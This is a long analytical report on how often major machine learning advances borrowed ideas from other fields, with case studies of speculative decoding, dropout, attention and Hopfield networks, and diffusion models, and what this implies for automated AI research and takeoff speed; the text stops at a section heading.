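# How Often Major Machine Learning Advances Came from Ideas in Other Fields, and Whether Automated Research Would Find Such Ideas

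## The question and the background needed to judge it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from examples instead of relying only on rules people wrote. Nearly everything now sold as artificial intelligence (AI) relies on it. Some of its best-known methods came partly from other sciences. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise a little at a time, drew on thermodynamics. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on psychology and control theory.

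AI companies are handing more and more of their research to AI systems, and much of that work consists of machine learning problems judged by machine learning's own measures of success. If large advances have often come from outside the field, as these cases suggest, research automated inside the field might miss the next ones. Progress would then speed up less than many forecasters expect, and might stall once the familiar ideas ran out. A couple of famous examples are not enough to test this claim, because people may remember them precisely for their unusual origins.

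### Models, training and loss

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes in data as numbers and produces an output, such as a label for a photograph or a guess at the next word of a sentence. Training means adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. To do this automatically, a computer needs a single number that measures how bad the outputs are, called the loss. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce it, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch.

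Most modern models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum before passing it on. A large enough network can approximate very complicated relations between input and output because of this non-linear function, without which the layers would reduce to one linear formula.

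A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. For every position it assigns a probability to each word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(word *i*, given the words before it)

where N is the number of words. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, a word at one eighth adds three bits, and a word the model was certain of adds nothing. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The connection is a close one, since a model with an average loss of two bits per word could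 store a long text in roughly two bits per word.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant. As Kaplan points out, the pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. An improvement in reinforcement learning could therefore make a model far more useful without changing its pretraining loss, which will make some ideas harder to value than others.

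### Computing power and ideas

Developers can get a better model by using more compute (arithmetic), usually along with more data, or by finding an algorithmic advance. An algorithmic advance is a change in how they build, train or run a model that gives better results from the same compute, or the same results from less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example of what compute alone can do. GPT-3 was basically a larger version of GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

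The contribution of ideas is harder to see, but researchers can estimate it by measuring how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over time. Forethought collected several such estimates. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the research group Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to efficiency growing between about 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

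Such figures also omit advances that let a model do things no earlier model could do, however much compute it used. Forethought suspects that these new capabilities have mattered more than efficiency. One of its examples is the use of human feedback to turn a predictor of internet text into an assistant. The two kinds of gain are hard to separate, because a developer who makes training more efficient can use the saved compute for a larger model.

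Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, combines compute and ideas in a product (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*):

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an algorithmic advance expressed as the factor by which it makes each unit of compute more effective. If a laboratory trains with ten times as much compute as before and uses new ideas that make each unit three times as effective, it gets roughly the results that thirty times the original compute would have given without those ideas.

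Compute depends on money, chip factories and electricity, while a new idea depends on somebody thinking of it. Once an idea is published, anyone can easily copy it, so ideas can also come from other fields. For example, a physicist can publish mathematics with no thought of AI, and a machine learning researcher can use it decades later. The two factors are not fully separate, though, because laboratories need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

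### What AI already does in AI research

By the end of 2026, AI does a substantial part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. According to a later news report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company says Claude leads a quarter of the work of building its next models.

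The best outside estimate of the effect comes from METR. A small METR team examined research at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

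If the doubling is real and compute is still growing as before, the production of ideas must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Ideas would have to come 3 times as fast if they used to supply half of all growth in effective compute, and 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. Cotra arrives at the same range.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, counts this among the report's central conclusions but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A shortage of ideas from other fields would be such a bottleneck. A year of fast progress is weak evidence against it, because a field can keep advancing for quite a while on ideas it has already absorbed before the shortage shows.

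The kind of work matters as much as the amount. On November 20 METR published a broader update on what public models can do, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The article says such work may lag behind coding and mathematics because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Success is also vague and slow to appear when searching another field, such as statistical physics, for a useful idea.

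### Narrow pipelines and general-purpose models

A narrow pipeline is an automated research system that proposes changes to AI systems, tests them, and keeps those that improve a fixed score. Anthropic runs a small one each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Anthropic reports that this loop now produces far larger speed-ups than a skilled person manages in a working day. The people who set up the task chose in advance what to improve and how to measure it.

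Some researchers expect automated AI research to be a very large search. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One professor described the process as "essentially a humongous search" through the settings that developers choose when they train and run a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work that way. Such a search is unlikely to find an idea from another field, because somebody has to add the idea to the list of options before the search can try it. Even then, the idea may need several changes at once before it improves the score, and a system that keeps only immediate improvements will discard the early steps.

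A general-purpose model, such as Claude or one of its main competitors, is an AI model trained on text from all fields and not built for one research task. Its training data includes far more physics, biology and economics than any machine learning researcher could read, so it seems well suited to finding ideas from outside machine learning.

Both terms can apply to the same system. In Anthropic's speed test, a general-purpose model makes proposals inside a narrow pipeline that selects among them using a fixed score. A system can therefore contain knowledge of thermodynamics but never have occasion to use it. Any test of automated research has to distinguish what the model could propose from what the pipeline allows.

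### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does most AI research. The case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI, possibly without any new chips. But each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Forethought compares these two effects using the past rate of software progress and the growth in the number of human researchers in the field, and concludes that the feedback loop is probably stronger. In that case, the first systems able to automate AI research fully could produce dramatically better ones within months. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, roughly how much improvement each increase in research effort produces.

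Ideas from other fields complicate this calculation. When machine learning researchers adopted a method from physics, measures of software progress included the gain, but counts of AI researchers left out the physicists whose work produced the method. Past returns may therefore overstate what the field could have achieved on its own. The historical figure remains a fair guide if automated researchers can keep borrowing ideas as people did, but it is too high if they cannot.

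Anthropic responds to such worries in *When AI builds itself* by arguing that "eureka" moments are rare in AI. Its examples are the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for any given input. It says ideas of that size come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does very well. This seems right as a description of daily work, but it is less useful for judging speed. If automation makes the work between big ideas ten times faster, several years of it would take a few months, and waiting for the next big idea would take up most of the time. Anthropic also describes a future, which it considers unlikely, in which progress levels off until someone finds a replacement for the Transformer.

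Researchers disagree about whether AI can supply ideas of that size. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in the late summer of 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. Two others thought that generating ideas was easy and that the real obstacle was telling good ones from bad. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the interviews are more useful for understanding what researchers disagree about than for judging who is right. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts also disagreed on the larger question of whether further automation would make progress accelerate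 or plateau. It warned that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because each camp starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Five questions

The claim about outside ideas combines several questions that need different evidence. In this report, an "import" is an idea, method or piece of mathematics that another field developed and machine learning then used.

1. How often were major advances imports? This calls for a rule about what counts and a list of advances that nobody drew up with their origins in mind.
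2. How much did the imports add? Ten small borrowings may matter less than one home-grown design that every laboratory uses.
3. How long had the imports been available? The lag is the number of years between an idea's publication in its source field and its effective use in machine learning.
4. Do automated systems find such ideas? The answer may differ between a narrow pipeline and a general-purpose model with a freer task.
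5. What follows for takeoff speed?

The answer to the first question does not settle the last. Even if half of all advances came from outside the field, it would not follow that automated research will go half as fast. To see why, suppose that half of the major advances in machine learning were imports, and that the field took up one import every two years.

Suppose first that each of these ideas had been published thirty years before anyone in machine learning used it. If other fields produce one such idea every two years, there are fifteen usable but unused ideas at any time. Automated researchers that could find them, and that worked ten times as fast as people, would use five a year. Even with new ideas arriving, the supply would last a little over three years. Until then, dependence on other fields would not hold AI research back.

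Now imagine that machine learning had always taken up each idea as soon as another field published it. There would be no unused ideas left to import, so automated researchers working ten times as fast would still have to wait for physicists to produce the next one (unless AI sped up physics as well). Imports make up half of the advances in both cases, but only the first case allows a burst of several years.

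Real lags are harder to interpret than these. An idea may have gone unused for thirty years after publication because nobody in machine learning came across it, in which case a system that reads everything could have found it much sooner. Or researchers may have known about it all along but had no computer fast enough to make it work, and better reading would not have helped.

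## Deciding what counts as an idea from another field

Machine learning papers mention other fields for different reasons. Some use a working procedure from another field, some describe an analogy that encouraged the inventors, and some point out a resemblance noticed only later. Counting all three together would overstate how much machine learning depends on other fields.

Three questions sort most cases:

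1. Does the original paper cite a source from another field?
2. What would be missing from the method without that source?
3. Did the inventors know the source at the time?

An advance is a *working import* if its inventors knew the outside idea and the finished method still uses that idea's mechanism or mathematics. It is *inspiration only* if the outside idea prompted the inventors but the method uses none of its mechanism or mathematics. An *after-the-fact likeness* is a resemblance to an outside idea that someone noticed after the method existed, and it never counts as an import. An *internal advance* builds on ideas already used in machine learning.

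Most advances combine ideas from several sources. This report counts an advance as a working import if the method would not work without at least one part from another field, even if the rest came from machine learning. This rule leans toward counting advances as imports. The classifications are this report's own judgments, so each comes with its reason.

### Speculative decoding, a working import

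A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computer has to read all the model's parameters from memory for every token. Much of its capacity for arithmetic sits idle during these reads. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses that idle capacity to check several tokens at once. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens. The large model checks all the predictions in a single parallel run, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own.

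The idea comes from processor design. When a program reaches a fork, a modern processor guesses which branch the program will take and starts work on it before the answer is known. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the work. Engineers call this speculative execution. The 2022 paper cites a 1985 article on the subject and a computer architecture textbook, so the inventors plainly knew their source. The method would not exist without the guessing, checking and discarding it shares with speculative execution.

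They still had to adapt the idea, because a processor's guess is either right or wrong, while a language model usually picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) gives the example of two models that both spread their probability evenly over the same 100 options. Their probabilities are identical, but their random picks will match only 1% of the time.

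So they replaced exact matching with a rule based on probabilities. Say the small model gives token *x* a probability of q(x), and the large model gives it p(x). The program accepts a guess of *x* with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection it draws a replacement, choosing each token in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total probability of ending up with *x* is then

min(p(x), q(x)) + [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] = p(x)

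where the first term covers accepted guesses and the second covers replacements. The result is exactly the probability that the large model would have given *x* on its own, so the text comes faster and no worse.

The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's guesses. If it accepts each guess with probability α, and the small model makes γ guesses per round, each run of the large model yields an average of (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens. For α = 0.8 and five guesses, that is about 3.7 tokens instead of one. In Leviathan and colleagues' tests, the method sped up an 11-billion-parameter model by up to 3.4 times. *Mirror Speculative Decoding* describes a newer variant that reaches speed-ups of 2.8 to 5.8 times on models with 14 to 66 billion parameters.

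The lag was 37 years, counted from the 1985 article. But the method needs a network that can score many tokens at once, and the Transformer, which does this well, dates from 2017. So a researcher who had read everything could have saved perhaps five years.

### Blockwise parallel decoding, an internal advance

Machine learning already had a very similar method. *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) added extra outputs to a Transformer to predict several future tokens at once. The original model then checked the predictions in parallel and kept the longest run that matched its own choices. This worked only when the model always picked its most probable token, but it made translation up to 3.3 times as fast with a small loss of quality.

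The paper starts from the Transformer's ability to score all positions of a text together, and it cites only machine learning papers. The lack of outside citations is weak evidence that no outside idea was involved. The three Google researchers who wrote it very probably knew how processors guess ahead, and this may have helped them. But the rule requires positive evidence of an outside source, and there is none here, so the paper counts as an internal advance.

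In March 2022, eight months before speculative decoding appeared, Xia, Ge and colleagues also had the idea of using one model to draft a block of words and a second to verify it. Their method, described in *Lossless Speedup of Autoregressive Translation with Generalized Aggressive Decoding*, made translation about three times as fast as a standard system. They credited an earlier method for correcting grammar, which guesses that the corrected sentence will be the same as the original and then checks the guess.

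Speculative decoding is a working import because its inventors took the mechanism from processors. But machine learning researchers twice arrived at guess-and-check without citing processor design, so the field would probably have had something much like it anyway. Since a mechanism can be a working import even if the field could have found it independently, a count of imports will tend to overstate how much machine learning needed other sciences.

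### Dropout, inspiration only

A large network trained on too little data can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, reduced this problem with a procedure called dropout. For each training example, the program switches off each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with a probability of one half. This prevents a unit from depending on particular other units to correct its errors. After training, the program keeps all the units on and halves their outgoing weights to compensate. On ImageNet, a large test of image recognition, dropout cut their network's error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

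Hinton and colleagues mention biology only at the very end of their dropout paper. They first explain dropout as a computationally efficient way to average the predictions of a huge number of networks, and compare it with two established methods of machine learning and statistics. They then note "an intriguing similarity" to a 2008 theory of why sex evolved. According to that theory, sexual reproduction keeps breaking up sets of genes that work well only together, which favours genes that are useful in many combinations.

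Two years later, *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) moved the theory to the start of its section on motivation. It also added a comparison with conspiracies, in which ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. The method itself involves neither genes nor plots, so a programmer who knew neither comparison could write the same code and get the same results.

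Dropout therefore counts as inspiration only, but this classification is less certain than the one for speculative decoding because it relies on the inventors' 2014 statement. Judged by the 2012 paper alone, dropout could equally well be classed as an after-the-fact likeness. insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015) even describes a talk in which Hinton used an advance in machine learning, evidently dropout, to support the biological theory.

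### Attention and Hopfield networks, an after-the-fact likeness

A Transformer uses an operation called attention to gather information from other parts of a text. Each word has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares one word's query *q* with the keys of all the words to get a score for each, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one. The output for that word is the weighted average of all the values.

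A Hopfield network is a model of memory from 1982 that stores patterns and recovers a complete one from a damaged copy. It does so by repeatedly changing its state to lower a quantity called energy. In 2020 the paper *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) introduced a modern version that works with continuous numbers, and showed that its update has the same form as attention:

attention: output = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

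Hopfield update: new state = softmax(β qXᵀ) X

K holds the keys, V the values and X the stored patterns, one per row. Each key has length d, and β sets how heavily the network weights the closest match. If K and V both equal X, and β is 1/√d, the two lines are identical.

Transformers have used attention since 2017, so their designers cannot have copied a Hopfield network that first appeared in 2020. Earlier Hopfield networks existed, but they used a different update rule.

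The match is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) limits the match to a layer with a single attention unit and no learned transformations of its inputs. A working Transformer has many such units and learns separate transformations for its queries, keys and values. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) adds that a Transformer passes its data once through a stack of different layers, while a Hopfield network repeats one update until it settles. The likeness may still lead to a better method, but that method would have to be judged separately.

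### Which fields count as "other"

Much of machine learning grew out of statistics, optimisation (the mathematics of finding the best settings for a system) and computing, and many researchers work in more than one of these fields. For example, the statistician Leo Breiman published bagging, an averaging method, in the journal *Machine Learning*, so it could reasonably count as either an import from statistics or an advance within machine learning.

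No boundary suits every purpose, so the counts use three rules:

- The strict rule counts only working imports from outside computing, statistics and optimisation.
- The middle rule counts all working imports, including those from these three neighbours.
- The broad rule counts working imports plus inspiration only.

Signal processing, which developed in electrical engineering, is an outside field under all three. The four examples come out like this:

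| Case | Verdict | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | Working import from processor design | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dropout | Inspiration only, from evolutionary biology | No | No | Yes |
| Attention's match with Hopfield networks | After-the-fact likeness | No | No | No |
| Blockwise parallel decoding | Internal advance | No | No | No |

The totals are zero, one and two. On a longer list, the choice of boundary can change the result more than any single verdict. Suppose that, of twenty advances, two took their mechanism from physics or biology and six took theirs from statistics, optimisation or computing. The strict rule would give 10% and the middle rule 40%, even if everyone agreed on the history.

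The strict count is the most relevant to the worry about automated research, because any system built to do machine learning will have ample knowledge of statistics, optimisation and programming but is much less certain to use thermodynamics. The middle count is better for asking how much machine learning owes to research done elsewhere.

Sternlicht and Hope (2025) classify ideas differently in *CHIMERA*. They used a language model to collect cases from AI papers in which the authors say they combined ideas or took inspiration from something. They assign ideas to disciplines largely by the subject groups of the preprint server arXiv, which places processor design under computer science but gives statistics its own group. Their scheme would therefore count speculative decoding as an idea from inside the field and a borrowing from statistics as one from outside it.

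The field that receives the idea also has to be defined. Normal Computing's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in AI*, a company blog post, includes classical statistical algorithms in its definition of AI, so it lists sampling methods that scientists at Los Alamos developed in the 1940s as successes of physics in AI. This report counts an idea as an import only once machine learning uses it.

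### People who change fields

Some ideas come from a researcher's background in another field and are never cited. Geoffrey Hinton studied psychology and worked as a carpenter before going to Edinburgh to study AI, according to *Geoffrey Hinton interview*. Someone with that history may approach a problem differently from a colleague trained only in computer science, without being able to name a paper that influenced them. Normal Computing also raises the possibility that physicists build physics-like models because physics is what they know.

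An inventor's training is therefore coded separately and does not make an advance an import. Otherwise everything Hinton worked on, including dropout, would count as an import from psychology. Coding training separately also helps with the question about automation, because if most imports arrived with people who had changed fields, an automated laboratory would need some substitute for them.

### Where the coding can go wrong

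Accounts of where a method came from change after it succeeds. The remark connecting sex and dropout was hesitant at first, but by December 2014 *Neural Network Regularization via Robust Weight Factorization* (2014) stated plainly that the biological idea motivated the method. Xia and colleagues went further by retitling their own paper *Speculative Decoding: Exploiting Speculative Execution for Accelerating Seq2seq Generation*, although its first version does not credit processor design or mention speculative execution. A coder who read only the later title would record a working import. The survey *Beyond the Speculative Game* (Zhang, Liu and Song, 2024) groups blockwise decoding with methods based on speculative execution, which describes how blockwise decoding works but is not evidence of where Stern and colleagues got it. Coding from the earliest version of a paper guards against these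 errors. Later recollections may support a verdict of inspiration only, but never one of working import.

Famous examples are a biased sample. Normal Computing chose its cases to show what physics has given AI, and *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, emphasises advances that drew on the study of the brain. Such articles are evidence that AI imports ideas, but not of how often, because they leave out the advances that owed nothing to the field in question. The cases they include also need checking. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) reviewed the historical claims and concluded that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. A fair count classifies by origin every item on a neutral list, such as the components of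 a current language model.

Most failed imports never become widely known. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh, Hinton calls the Boltzmann machine, a type of network based on statistical physics, "a great idea that never worked that well". We know about that failure because its inventor is famous. Sternlicht and Hope found nearly 7,000 links between disciplines in AI papers from 2019 to 2024, which gives some sense of how many other imports there are. Their software makes mistakes, so the figure is rough, but even if fifty of those links had led to major advances, the success rate would be below 1%. That rate is different from the share of major advances that are imports, and it matters to anyone deciding how much computing power to use for testing outside ideas.

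Any method can also be traced back to mathematics. Dropout switches off units by drawing Bernoulli variables, so one could credit it to eighteenth-century probability theory. Normal Computing concedes a version of this point when it asks whether physics and AI resemble each other only because both use the same mathematics. The remedy is to trace each method back only one step, to the source its inventors used. By this rule, speculative decoding comes from processor design, even though the proof that it preserves the large model's probabilities is elementary probability theory. Mathematics counts as the source only when the inventors took a particular result directly from mathematicians.

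Careful coders will still disagree. Sternlicht and Hope had two trained annotators with scientific doctorates read the same abstracts. The annotators' agreement on whether a paper described such a combination was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they agreed that a paper did, they seldom disagreed about the combination's type. Judgments about old inventions are unlikely to be more reliable, so a difference of one or two items between counts means very little.

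## Tracing diffusion models back to physics and statistics

The image generators DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time. The method has two separate origins, one in thermodynamics and one in statistics. It began to rival the best image generators only in 2020, when researchers combined the two approaches.

### What the 2015 paper took from physics

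A generative model learns which images are probable and then produces new ones. A network can easily give every image a positive number that is larger for more realistic images, but turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing each one by their total over all possible images. Statisticians call this total the normalising constant. Nobody can compute it, because even at 32 by 32 pixels there are about 10^7398 possible colour images.

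Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, found a way around the problem in the physics of systems that have not yet reached equilibrium, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. The ink's position is hard to describe just after it lands and easy to describe once it has spread evenly, and physics describes the small steps in between. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues similarly added noise to images in many small steps until no structure remained, then trained a network to reverse each step. The network therefore has to describe only small changes rather than all images at once.

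Jascha Sohl-Dickstein was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who worked on generative models and had a side interest in nonequilibrium thermodynamics, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*. In 2011 he had published a method in the journal *Physical Review Letters* for fitting probabilistic models.

One of the ideas he and his colleagues used is the Jarzynski equality, which the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly pushes a system from one state to another, starting from equilibrium at temperature T, and measures the work W each time. Then

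average of e^(−W/kT) = e^(−ΔF/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two states, which is the work an infinitely slow push would take. The equality holds even for fast pushes. Free energy is essentially the logarithm of a normalising constant, so the same equation lets a computer compare two normalising constants by following random paths from one distribution to another. Machine learning researchers knew this technique as annealed importance sampling, from a 2001 paper by the statistician Radford Neal.

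The 2015 model calculates the probability of an image x₀ in a similar way, as an average over the random paths that turn it into noise:

p(x₀) = average of [ p(x_N) × product over all steps of p(x_(t−1) | x_t) / q(x_t | x_(t−1)) ]

Here N is the number of steps, q is the probability of a noising step, and p is the model's probability for the reverse step. A computer can evaluate every factor. If the steps are infinitely small and the network reverses them perfectly, all paths give the same value, so one path is enough. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out that this corresponds to a quasi-static process in physics, which is so slow that the system stays in equilibrium.

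"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" also relies on a result from probability theory, for which it cites a 1949 paper by the mathematician William Feller. If a noising step is small and Gaussian (following a bell curve), its reversal is Gaussian too, so the network only has to supply the centre and width of the curve at each step.

### How the model works

The form that later researchers adopted comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They scale the pixel values of an image x₀ to lie between −1 and 1. Each forward step then shrinks the image slightly and adds noise:

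x_t = √(1−β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · (new noise)

The small number β_t sets how much noise step t adds, and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. Each step also shrinks the data, which stops the total variance from growing.

A program can jump straight to any step, because independent Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise. Write α_t for 1−β_t. After two steps, the image has been multiplied by √(α₁α₂), and the noise has variance α₂(1−α₁) + (1−α₂) = 1−α₁α₂. The pattern continues, so if ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to step t,

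x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is a single draw of noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Halfway through, ᾱ is about 0.08, so the image has a weight of 0.28 and the noise a weight of 0.96. At the end ᾱ is about 4×10⁻⁵ and the image has a weight of about 0.006. Almost nothing of it is left, which is why a generator can start from pure noise.

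During training, the program picks an image and a random step, adds noise using the formula above, and has the network ε_θ guess the noise:

loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of squared errors over all pixel values. To make a new image, the program works backwards from step 1,000 to step 1:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

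The sampler subtracts part of the predicted noise at each step and rescales the result. At every step except the last, it then adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t.

### A second route through statistics

In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser Stefano Ermon reached a similar method from a different starting point. They trained a network to estimate the "score" of the data, which in statistics means the gradient of log p(x). It gives the direction in which changing an image slightly increases its probability fastest. The score does not depend on the normalising constant Z. If p(x) = q(x)/Z, then log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z, and log Z drops out of the gradient because it is the same for every image.

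The difficulty is that nobody knows the true score of a collection of photographs. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, showed how to fit a model's score s(x) to it anyway. Using integration by parts, he rewrote the squared distance between the two scores as

average of [ ½‖s(x)‖² + sum over i of ∂s_i/∂x_i ] + constant

which needs only example data. Hyvärinen credits the trick to earlier work on independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. He presented score matching as a method of statistical estimation but published it in a machine learning journal, so it could belong to either field.

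The derivatives in that formula are slow to compute for a large network. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) mainly used a faster version that Pascal Vincent had published in 2011. The program adds noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x, giving x̃, and trains the network to output −(x̃−x)/σ², which points from the noisy image back towards the clean one. The network that does this best has learned the score of the noisy data.

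To turn scores into images, they used Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

x ← x + (δ/2) · s(x) + √δ · z

with a small step size δ and fresh noise z. Each update moves the image in a more probable direction and gives it a random kick. The equation goes back to Paul Langevin's 1908 theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. *Video Diffusion Models* (2024) credits its use for sampling to a 1981 paper by the physicist Giorgio Parisi. By 2019 it was already familiar in machine learning, so Song and Ermon did not have to go to physics for it.

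Langevin dynamics alone did not work well. In one test, Song and Ermon used data in two separate clusters, one with four fifths of the points. Inside a cluster, the score is the same whatever share of the data the cluster holds, so the samples came out in the wrong proportions. The network also had no examples from the empty space between clusters, where sampling often starts. To solve these problems, they trained one network on ten levels of noise, began sampling at the strongest level, and lowered it gradually. With a single low noise level, the method failed to produce reasonable images. They took the idea of gradually lowering the noise from simulated annealing, an optimisation method modelled on the slow cooling of metal, and from Neal's annealed importance sampling.

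Song told Quanta Magazine that he had not known about diffusion models at all, and that Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after publication to point out the connection. The two training tasks are in fact nearly identical. For a diffusion model, the score of a noisy image given the clean one is

−(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x₀)/(1−ᾱ_t) = −ε/√(1−ᾱ_t)

so a network that predicts the noise is estimating the score, up to a known factor.

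### The 2020 results

Ho and colleagues used this connection to redesign the 2015 model. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistical features of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 images, Song and Ermon's model had scored 25.32, and the new model scored 3.17. The best competing model that did not use labels for the images' contents scored 3.26. It was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to make images and another to detect fakes.

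Quanta Magazine reports that the new models matched or surpassed all their competitors on one benchmark, but this is too generous. The same type of GAN scored 2.67 with labels, where lower scores are better. On 256-by-256 pictures of bedrooms, a GAN called StyleGAN scored 2.65, compared with 4.90 for the best diffusion model.

Much of the improvement came from a small change to the loss. The loss derived from the 2015 model gives each step's error its own weight. Ho and colleagues got an FID of 13.51 when they trained a network to predict noise using those weights, and 3.17 when they dropped the weights. Under one of the two settings they tried for σ_t, the original weights make an error at the second step count more than 25 times as much as the same error at the last. Much of the training therefore went into predicting noise too faint to see.

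Dropping the weights also made the model slightly worse at compressing images, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value. Compression was an established way to score generative models, and the best models needed only 2.80 bits. A pipeline that kept only changes that improved compression would have rejected this change, which made diffusion models competitive.

### Joining the two lines

Yang Song and Sohl-Dickstein then worked together. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the separate noise levels with a continuous random process:

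dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

The function f describes the steady drift of the data, g sets the strength of the noise, and dw is an infinitesimal random kick. In 1982 the control theorist Brian Anderson had shown that the reverse of such a process obeys an equation of the same kind:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · ∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

Here time runs backwards, dw̄ is again a random kick, and ∇log p_t(x) is the score at time t. The designer chooses f and g, so the score is the only unknown, and score matching estimates it. The 2015 model and Song and Ermon's method are step-by-step approximations of two such processes. With a better network and new ways of sampling, Song and colleagues reduced the FID on CIFAR-10 to 2.20. They also derived an equation without random kicks that produces the same distribution of images.

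### Why the 2015 paper had little effect for five years

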